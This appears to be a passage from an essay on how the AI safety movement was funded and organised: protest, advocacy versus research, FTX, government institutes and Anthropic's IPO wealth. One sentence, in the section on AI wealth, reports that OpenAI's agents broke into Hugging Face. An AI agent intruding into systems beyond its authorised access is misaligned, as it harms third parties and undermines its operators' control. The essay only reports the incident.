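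It is fair to ask whether anyone would have marched, because few people outside specialist circles thought about AI at all until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Even afterwards, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US found that protests were often tiny, because people who really understood the problem "tend to not like protesting". That may be true of the people the field had recruited, many of whom came from a few elite universities and a forum devoted to careful argument. But it is weak evidence of how nurses or trade unionists would have responded, since hardly anyone had asked them.

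*The social alignment problem*, a critique posted on LessWrong, argued that people in the movement had given up on public outreach before seriously trying it. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI made a similar complaint about outreach to lawmakers in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026). He wrote that most policymakers had never heard of the danger of extinction, but policy groups acted as if the hard part were persuading them, and so worried too much about looking respectable.

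The best argument against a popular campaign is that it would have been too rigid. Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, points out that a crowd, unlike a small elite, cannot change its demands whenever the technology changes. Britain's Leave campaign united people with many different grievances around one policy, and nobody could easily have moved them to another. A mass movement formed in 2015 might still be defending demands designed for the AI of that time.

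Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks experts underrate the public's ability to follow complex subjects. She also argues that an unpopular protest can help its cause. Insulate Britain annoyed many people by blocking major roads, but her group's researchers credit it with drawing attention to home insulation, and more moderate campaigners then won policy changes.

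Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British abolitionists, who combined pressure inside Parliament with a popular campaign. They needed 20 years to end the slave trade alone, from the founding of their committee in 1787 to the act of 1807. That will seem too slow to anyone who expects human-level AI within a few years, but it is also a reason to start early. Only the founders of the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute were in a position to do that, and a campaign begun in 2005 would have had 20 years by 2025.

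Protesters did eventually appear, gathering outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the field might never get what it wants without a broader base.

### Three researchers for every advocate

Even in its policy work, the field favoured research over advocacy. In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and he thought the ratio should be reversed. He argued that researchers had already produced about a dozen good policy ideas, but nobody was turning them into legislation or pressing for their passage. He thought more research could not make up for this, because even the best idea needs many people to argue for it. He also found it unclear who was supposed to read the papers, or what those readers would do differently.

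Among grantmakers, he counted four academically minded people for every political advocate. Advocates made up 20 percent of grantmakers and 25 percent of the field, which fits his suspicion that grantmakers prefer research because it is familiar. However, the figures would look the same if grantmakers and grantees had come through the same pipeline, without any grantmaker favouring people like himself.

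He did the sorting himself and ran an advocacy group that needed money, so both ratios deserve some caution. Nobody knows the right ratio. American tax law limits lobbying by charities, which would push almost any foundation towards research.

The Center for AI Policy was the kind of organisation he thought the field lacked, and it closed after five funders refused it money. He complained that they had never told him what they expected for $2 million, including how many bills the Center should have helped to edit, how often the press should have quoted it, and how many meetings it should have held with congressional officials. If he had known this in 2023, he wrote, he might have refused the job as impossible on that budget, or changed the Center's work to meet the targets. By comparison, a network of political committees friendly to the AI industry started in August 2025 with more than $100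 million.

Open Philanthropy's doubts about the Center's political skills were an ordinary reason to refuse a grant, so the closure alone does not show a prejudice against advocacy. The Center's main difficulty was that it had few other funders to approach. A charity that one foundation considers clumsy can usually try others with a different idea of political skill, but these five funders exchanged advice and hired from the same circles.

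### Would universities have done it differently?

Universities were the other obvious home for the field, but by 2016 Karnofsky had concluded that "there simply is no mainstream academic or other field" with the expertise to judge the risks of advanced AI. He thought nobody had clearly considered those risks more carefully than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. According to Taillandier and colleagues, Open Philanthropy's first look at the subject had consisted of informal talks with researchers and investors who had already publicly warned about the risks. Those talks were a poor way to find people outside that group with relevant knowledge.

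Still, Karnofsky was probably right that few such experts existed. Like the professor who feared for his funding, a computer scientist who wanted to join the field risked losing grants and students. Newcomers without academic careers risked much less, so the movement drew heavily on people outside the usual academic paths, who then trained others like themselves.

If the movement had been based in universities, its research would have been checked more. *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* lists too little contact with academia as one of its errors, partly because research on the movement's forums gets less peer review and is of lower quality on average. Universities would also have brought delay and paperwork, which were one reason GovAI's staff were ready to leave Oxford. The field would probably have studied different topics too, because the safety research that later grew up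 at the main academic conferences barely touches several of the movement's favourites.

### What other causes can tell us

Worry about AI evidently did not have to produce a cluster of small nonprofits in Berkeley and London. AI ethics is the closest comparison, since other people were responding to the same technology at about the same time, and it took a different form. Campos and Schiff trace it to older work on the ethics of engineering and computing, and it now has branches in philosophy, sociology, communications and several other disciplines. It has its own conferences and has created new jobs inside companies, and governments' AI strategies very often devote large sections to it. Its researchers also study people and working systems far more often than safety researchers do.

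The comparison is weaker than it looks, because researchers in the two fields study different questions. Investigating a biased hiring system requires seeing its decisions, while finding out whether a new model can deceive its makers requires access to the model itself. Campos and Schiff also do not say who funds AI ethics, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the donors and how much from the subject or the researchers' training.

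AI safety and AI ethics researchers could perhaps have become allies. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, set out in 2022 to start a "Slow AI" movement. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development the next year, she and others in AI ethics attacked the proposal for dwelling on extinction. Safety researchers had often dismissed the ethicists' concerns. One LessWrong reader had heard that ethicists rebuffed attempts at contact, but added that "maybe we are just bad at politics and coalition-building".

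People in AI safety were on good terms with the AI companies. In an essay read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined oil firms and Greenpeace belonging to one "fossil fuel community" and going to the same parties, and said that AI safety worked like that. Campos and Schiff think such friendships may discourage donors from funding anything too hostile to the companies' leaders.

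They also compare AI safety with the climate and animal movements, which presented their causes early on as social problems. AI safety's founders presented theirs as a technical problem, which left the public with little to do, because hardly anyone can help align an AI in the way that anyone can eat less meat. Henry Spira, a pioneer of the animal movement, won changes from large companies such as Revlon with few resources. He threatened their reputations with advertisements and demonstrations while continuing to talk to their employees. AI safety also faces a handful of companies, but it has mostly talked to them without applying this kind of public pressure.

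These comparisons show that a small group can build a popular movement against powerful firms, but they do not show that AI safety could have become one. Climate campaigners can measure carbon dioxide and animal campaigners can photograph a cage, whereas the harm that AI safety exists to prevent mostly lies in the future. Famous movements are also a biased sample, because campaigns that never won public support are easy to forget. Campos and Schiff themselves suggest that AI safety may most resemble other expert-led efforts, such as nuclear safety and the open-source internet. If so, a difficult technical subject may produce an elite movement regardless of who starts it.

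### One movement in three fields

Taillandier and colleagues followed effective altruists into three fields, drawing on well over 200 interviews. This allows a comparison in which the movement stays roughly the same while the field changes.

| Field | What effective altruists found | What they mostly did |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected tropical diseases | Proven treatments, scientists and working charities | Ranked the charities and sent them money |
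| Cultured meat (grown from animal cells) | Some university researchers and an unproven technology | Funded nonprofits, joined companies and started new ones |
| AI safety | Hardly any recognised experts | Paid for the creation of a research field |

Effective altruists who took an interest in tropical diseases supported an existing organisation rather than building a closed world of their own. Alan Fenwick, a professor at Imperial College London, had founded the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative in 2002. When two effective altruist groups listed it as a top charity in 2011, it gained unexpected income and kept its own methods. In cultured meat, one interviewee guessed that effective altruists were a minority, making up 20 to 40 percent of the community. The emptier a field was when effective altruists arrived, the more of it they built themselves. This fits a path-dependent account, in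 which early arrivals matter most where nothing yet exists.

Members of the early network brought some of the same habits to other causes. One interviewee said that none of the main advocates of the movement's causes had an academic or professional background in them, and named Yudkowsky among several examples. People in cultured meat complained that effective altruists without expertise decided how best to spend money in that field. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities that help animals, followed a pattern familiar from AI safety. A philosophy graduate founded it in 2012, the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted it, and it became independent a year later. The technology of AI cannot explain why an animal charity started this way.

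The three studies began as separate projects, with different questions and in different years, so the contrasts between them are looser than those of a planned comparison. They also cannot show what AI safety would have been like without effective altruists, who are present in all three. AI ethics is a flawed comparison, but it comes closer to showing that.

### Was the network necessary?

One reason to think the early network mattered is that, as Campos and Schiff note, the founding community was at work before universities and most other institutions took up the problem. Donors had no degrees, courses or track records by which to judge applicants, so they could either trust people they knew or fund nobody. To explain the value of such grants, Campos and Schiff imagine a researcher called Alice. If ten other teams are following the same line of research, a grant to Alice adds little, because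 one of them would probably have found her results anyway. In 2005, and even in 2015, hardly any other teams existed, so early donations to AI safety may have made more difference than much larger ones today.

The movement's friendly relations with AI companies also helped it. In 2023 the heads of nearly all the leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Campos and Schiff think these signatures largely explain why the statement got so much press attention. The executives probably would not have signed if the movement had spent the previous ten years picketing their offices.

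This is a strong argument that the field needed a group like the early network. The harder it is to imagine other founders, the more the habits of the actual ones must have mattered.

### Did it crowd others out?

Critics can reply that the network not only filled a gap but also absorbed the worried people and donors that any rival would have needed. For years, a student who worried about AI could find courses, fellowships and offices for researchers, but very little for organisers. A rich person who worried about AI could get advice on giving from much the same people who ran the main fund. Without these ready-made choices, each of them might have started something different.

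The trouble with this argument is that effective altruists deliberately look for neglected problems. They will therefore tend to work where there are no rivals, even if they have never driven one away. To show crowding out, one would have to name a donor, campaigner or professor who was ready to act but held back because of the network.

The Center for AI Policy wanted the network's money, so it is not such a case. The professor who feared for his grants comes closer, but he was put off by other computer scientists' opinion of the subject. The network may have made that opinion worse by publishing so much on its own forums. It may equally have improved that opinion through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano helped write. Campos and Schiff count the paper among the works that brought the subject into universities.

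## Did later shocks and new money change which organisations are founded?

Before 2022 few donors outside the early network paid for work on AI risk, so nobody could see what founders would build with money from elsewhere. Since then the field has lost one large donor and gained funding from governments, venture capitalists and newly wealthy staff of AI companies. Each change provides a rough test of lock-in. If organisations were alike only because a few funders wanted them that way, founders with other backers should have built something different. If those founders still hired the same people and chose the same form, one foundation's money does not fully explain the pattern.

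### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Accounts of the fund's collapse often give a later total of about $160 million. Both totals cover all causes, and the fund's own breakdown for June puts AI at $20 million.

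| Area | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34 million |
| Biological risk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million |
| AI | 76 | $20 million |
| Empowering exceptional people | 18 | $10 million |
| Economic growth | 9 | $7 million |
| Everything else | 68 | $31 million |

FTX's AI grants averaged about $260,000, a quarter of the average for biological risk, so many of them probably funded individuals and projects rather than whole organisations. The 2026 dataset lists $18.7 million in AI safety grants by August and estimates the true figure at about $32 million. At that pace, the full-year total would have been $64 million, not far below Open Philanthropy's peak of $81.7 million for technical safety in 2021. FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic was still more than fifteen times as large as its safety grants.

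The fund took open applications and gave outsiders money to distribute, so it might have reached founders whom Open Philanthropy had overlooked. But its leaders came from the same circle. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had worked at Open Philanthropy, and one of its advisers, William MacAskill, had co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund gave $13.9 million to the Centre and $15 million to Longview, which listed both men as advisers. Those two gifts together exceeded everything the fund had given to AI by June.

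FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund's team had just resigned, writing that they were "devastated" that many committed grants would probably go unpaid. Recipients who had already been paid faced demands to return the money. Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of CEA and 80,000 Hours, agreed in 2023 to repay about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

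Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost FTX money, which left more of the field dependent on Open Philanthropy. But it did not replace all of the lost funding. Redwood Research, for example, had received $6.6 million from FTX in July 2022, and Open Philanthropy's own grants to Redwood fell by half in 2023.

The field's return to Open Philanthropy after losing a rival funder is weaker evidence of lock-in than it seems. Beckstead and MacAskill would probably have favoured many of the same founders as Open Philanthropy, so the rival had added money but little independent judgement about whom to fund.

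The scandal did change what people called themselves. Compact's *Misanthropic altruism*, an attack on the movement, says that many effective altruists renounced the name but kept the ideas. It also says that six grantmakers aligned with the movement gave out $1.25 billion in 2025. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety. Counting self-described effective altruists will therefore show a decline in the network's reach even where the same people hold the same jobs.

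### Governments as funders and employers

Britain set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023, which became the AI Safety Institute later that year. The United States, Canada and other countries then set up their own institutes. In the 2026 dataset, the British institute accounts for $159 million and ARIA, a British agency that funds speculative research, accounts for another $74 million. Canada's programme accounts for $36.5 million and Australia's for $19.7 million.

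These sums came from taxpayers, but the people who spent them had often worked in the field already. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, had helped to build GovAI and then worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who led its research, came from DeepMind and had also worked at OpenAI. The American institute made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety in 2024. The British taskforce's early partners included the Center for AI Safety and Christiano's former colleagues at ARC. Public and philanthropic funding sometimes overlapped too, since the US National Science Foundation ran its $20 million programme on safe learning systems in partnership with Open Philanthropy.

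A government hiring quickly had few other people to choose from, because hardly anyone outside AI companies and the early network's nonprofits had tested a large model by then. Personal connections may have sped up some of these appointments, but a minister who knew nobody in the field would probably have chosen similar people.

Governments changed the form of the organisations much more than they changed the staff. A state institute has advantages that were not available to a founder in Berkeley with a seed grant. It can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and hacking, and the British taskforce's advisory board included the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. AI companies also have different reasons to cooperate with a government, which could regulate them, than with a charity.

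Ministers can also redirect an institute in ways that donors rarely try with a charity. In 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The first staff did not control the institutes' names or official purposes, whatever habits they brought with them.

The British institute has since become a funder too. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers. Its partners included the Canadian institute, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and the incubator Halcyon Futures. A university mathematician with no contacts in AI safety can apply. But the partners come from government, an AI company and the existing field, so the fund combines these sources more than it offers an alternative to them.

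### Founders with other backing

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a professor in Montreal, was well enough known to start an organisation without an endorsement from anyone in Berkeley. In June 2025 he founded the nonprofit LawZero to build a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. The idea is similar to the "tool" that Holden Karnofsky urged the Singularity Institute to consider in 2012.

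LawZero started with about $30 million from donors that included Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences. Bengio, its founder, was an outsider with an independent reputation, his own research plan and a base far from the field's usual cities, but he still took money from its established donors. They had less hold over him than over most founders, because he could probably have raised the money elsewhere. Bengio has also taken positions at odds with the movement's old habit of placing people inside AI companies. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) describes his open letter asking workers at the leading companies to consider leaving.

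Venture-funded firms have moved further from the template. The 2026 dataset includes about $268 million of venture investment in safety start-ups, equal to roughly a third of the total value of the grants it lists. Professors at Carnegie Mellon co-founded Gray Swan, which tests and protects AI systems, and professors from several American universities started Virtue AI, which sells similar services. These founders had careers, students and reputations before they raised any money. Their firms have to please customers, and their investors expect a return.

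Paying customers also explain why such firms appeared when they did. Few businesses would have bought protection for AI agents in 2018, because few had any agents to protect. The early field probably had no security firms because there were no buyers, and grantmakers didn't need to discourage them. Some of the new firms also have ties to AI companies. Anthropic took part in a $50 million funding round for Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools.

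Protest groups differ from other AI safety organisations mainly in their aims, and some have similar origins. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in 2023. Holly Elmore, who leads its American sister organisation, previously worked at Rethink Priorities, which later hosted Apollo. PauseAI groups have raised some of their money through Manifund, which also supports conventional safety research.

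People who leave AI companies are still founding safety organisations and leading campaigns, much as Christiano and Beth Barnes did, but some now treat their former employers as opponents. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, spoke at the protest. Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Adler has co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies.

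### Coefficient Giving looks for founders

On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving and reorganised its work into 13 themed funds, each open to several donors. Until then it had relied mainly on Tuna and Moskovitz. Having more donors will make the foundation less vulnerable to either of them changing their mind. But donors who join a fund also let the foundation's staff choose the grants, so the change could give the staff's judgement more influence and the founders' money less.

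Its recent calls for proposals also seek more than research. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* invited technical research on the risk of AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* instead invites people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, saying there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". This is much of what Kidd had asked funders to do.

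An open call at least helps founders without introductions get their applications read. It also involves the funder earlier. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes "active grantmaking", in which a grantmaker might write a proposal for a new organisation and pitch it to possible founders, design a new funding programme, or suggest a new line of work to an existing grantee. According to the guide, this requires grantmakers to form their own views on which problems matter most.

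If conditions at founding leave lasting marks, a funder has more influence by supplying the founding plan than by renewing grants. Founders who write their own plan before looking for money may change it to suit a donor, but those who accept a donor's plan start with the donor's account of the problem, and perhaps with the donor's idea of what kind of organisation should solve it. The benefit is that a grantmaker can see gaps that founders miss. Founders tend to start organisations they already know how to run, so a central plan may be the quickest way to get an unfashionable one started.

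Single grants have become much larger. Resolution, a new organisation whose founder came from the British institute, has received $160 million, more than a hundred times Apollo's start-up award in 2023 and about as much as the 2026 dataset records for the entire British institute. Its founder's career suggests that a government post can now give a founder the kind of credibility that once came from a well-known safety researcher's reference. One grant of this size can change the field's make-up more than dozens of small foundings, so the number of new organisations is becoming a poor guide to what the field does.

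Other donors can now give without joining Coefficient Giving. Lightcone Commons lets them share the cost of a project, keep control of their own giving and leave at any time. Its operators, who also run LessWrong, promise to make it easy to defer to evaluators "with strong track records". Deferring is sensible for a donor with little time, but success in this field is hard to observe, so a strong track record may mostly mean having backed organisations that other insiders admire.

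### Anthropic's fortune

Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out the charitable commitments that depend on Anthropic's shares. The values below are converted to the listing price of $83 a share, and those for the staff are based on TechCrunch's estimates.

| Source | Approximate value | Commitment | Timing |
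|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has already transferred the shares | No timetable announced |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | Staff have pledged the shares | Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days |
| Company match | $46 billion | Depends on staff pledges | Follows the pledges |
| Seven co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | "Voluntary, revocable" | Most shares locked for up to a year |

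All these figures will change with the share price, and none of them shows how much will go to AI safety. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027, and charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for some of the money. Some staff may also use donor-advised funds, which let donors claim a tax deduction for a gift now and choose the charities later. These funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money could sit there for years.

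Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, Stan reports. If even one percent went to AI safety, the field would receive $400 million a year, nearly five times what Open Philanthropy gave to technical safety in its peak year.

Anthropic's matching scheme adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges, but only one for each share that a newer employee pledges. A $1 million pledge from a longer-serving employee therefore produces $4 million in giving, while the same pledge from a newer employee produces $2 million. TechCrunch's estimates imply an average match of about 2.3 to one, which would mean that longer-serving employees pledged roughly two thirds of the stock.

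According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many came from effective altruism. The company now has more than 5,000 staff, and most of its recent recruits may have no ties to either. But people who joined because of the early network's ideas are likely to direct a large part of the money. Co-founders Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei were interested in choosing causes even earlier. Pollard recounts that, as doctoral students, they spent a car journey discussing which charities could do the most good.

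Anthropic's first gifts only loosely follow effective altruist priorities. It has committed $200 million to research on AI and jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that places young workers in nonprofits, and $50 million to Bay Area charities, with a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme among the first recipients. In 2026 it also gave $40 million, or 9 percent of the total for these four commitments, to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates AI safeguards.

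The gift to Public First Action also departs from the older funders' preferences. Five of them had turned down the Center for AI Policy, which had a budget of about $2 million. Anthropic has now put twenty times as much into political advocacy, though this may not reassure advocates who need to criticise the company.

OpenAI's wealth could matter as much. When the company restructured in October 2025, its parent nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth around $130 billion. The foundation announced a first commitment of $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. A safety group that takes this money will be funded by the body that controls OpenAI.

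In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller company, offered up to $50,000 in credits for research on models that anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The credits pay for use of the company's own training service, so they widen access to computing power only for projects that suit that service.

### Does this wealth widen the field or tie it down?

The argument that the new wealth constrains the field starts with a loop that one effective altruist has described. The movement judged AI risk to be a top priority, so its members joined AI companies. Some of those companies became valuable and made their staff rich. The staff now give to organisations that the movement built, and some of those organisations oversee the companies.

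Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism has become too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that "humanists" should lead instead. The essay appeared on the website AI Frontiers on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Dan Hendrycks had warned on the same site that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs.

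These charges need different evidence, because a person's investments do not establish whether they want people to stay in control or would welcome a future run by machines. The financial charge is easier to check, because share ownership and grants leave records. It is also more relevant to path dependence, because it concerns which organisations will be able to pay their staff.

An independent nonprofit investigating one AI company can depend partly on money from donors invested in another. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Redwood has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which Moskovitz funds. His early stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, was expected to be worth billions when the company listed. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming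 "a derivative" of their valuations. None of this suggests that Redwood softened or sharpened its findings.

Owning shares in a company, or having worked there, does not guarantee loyalty to it. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article in which Moskovitz says that he and Tuna invested to promote safety. The newspaper also reports his fear that Anthropic is moving too fast for society to control. Coxon and Adler have likewise criticised companies they once worked for.

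People have moved in the opposite direction, from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, and this may matter as much as the money. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving the foundation after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude. He had led the team that examined the beliefs behind the foundation's priorities, including how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. Karnofsky had already joined Anthropic. When a company hires the people who shaped the main funder's views, it gains their expertise, and the funder then has to assess the company's critics without them.

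Anthropic argues that a careful company can succeed commercially and push its competitors to be careful too. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted "a race to the top on safety". On this view, the wealth is a reward for putting the movement's ideas into practice, and using it to fund more safety work is not suspicious. Critics such as Adler reply that building powerful AI is itself the danger, and better rules on conflicts of interest will not settle a disagreement that deep.

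A better argument that AI wealth could widen the field is that thousands of employees will not all want the same things, so a founder whom Coefficient Giving has refused could try dozens of other donors. If twenty donors each had an independent 10 percent chance of backing an unusual proposal, the founder would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one backer. If all twenty followed the same adviser, the chance would still be 10 percent.

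However, new donors have good reasons to follow an adviser, since they are busy and most have never run a foundation. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and the researcher Mia Taylor discuss why wealthy donors should consider letting others direct much of their giving. The field may become more varied than ever if donors choose a wide range of people for this, but if most choose the advisers their friends use, a circle that began with a few donors and two research groups will direct far more money than before.

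Dependence on AI shares also means that a fall in their price would hurt many organisations at once. Chen asked people with experience of AI safety funding how likely it was that the leading companies would lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One cited an estimate of 10 percent from Claude and said their own guess would have been higher. After such a fall, donors who held only these shares would have about a fifth of their money left. Older organisations with reserves would probably survive best.

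One of Chen's respondents suggested that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less useful in a world where AI had stalled. That is true only if the crash happens because progress stops. A company could also lose its value because a cheaper rival overtook it or, in Chen's example, because a government shut it down. Powerful AI might then keep advancing while the money for studying its dangers disappeared.

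Safety organisations also have a conflict of interest here. If a campaign persuaded governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, the shares that fund the field would probably lose value. Donors who have already given their shares away would lose nothing personally, but the charities waiting for that money would receive less. A nonprofit with other income could support a halt without risking its own budget.
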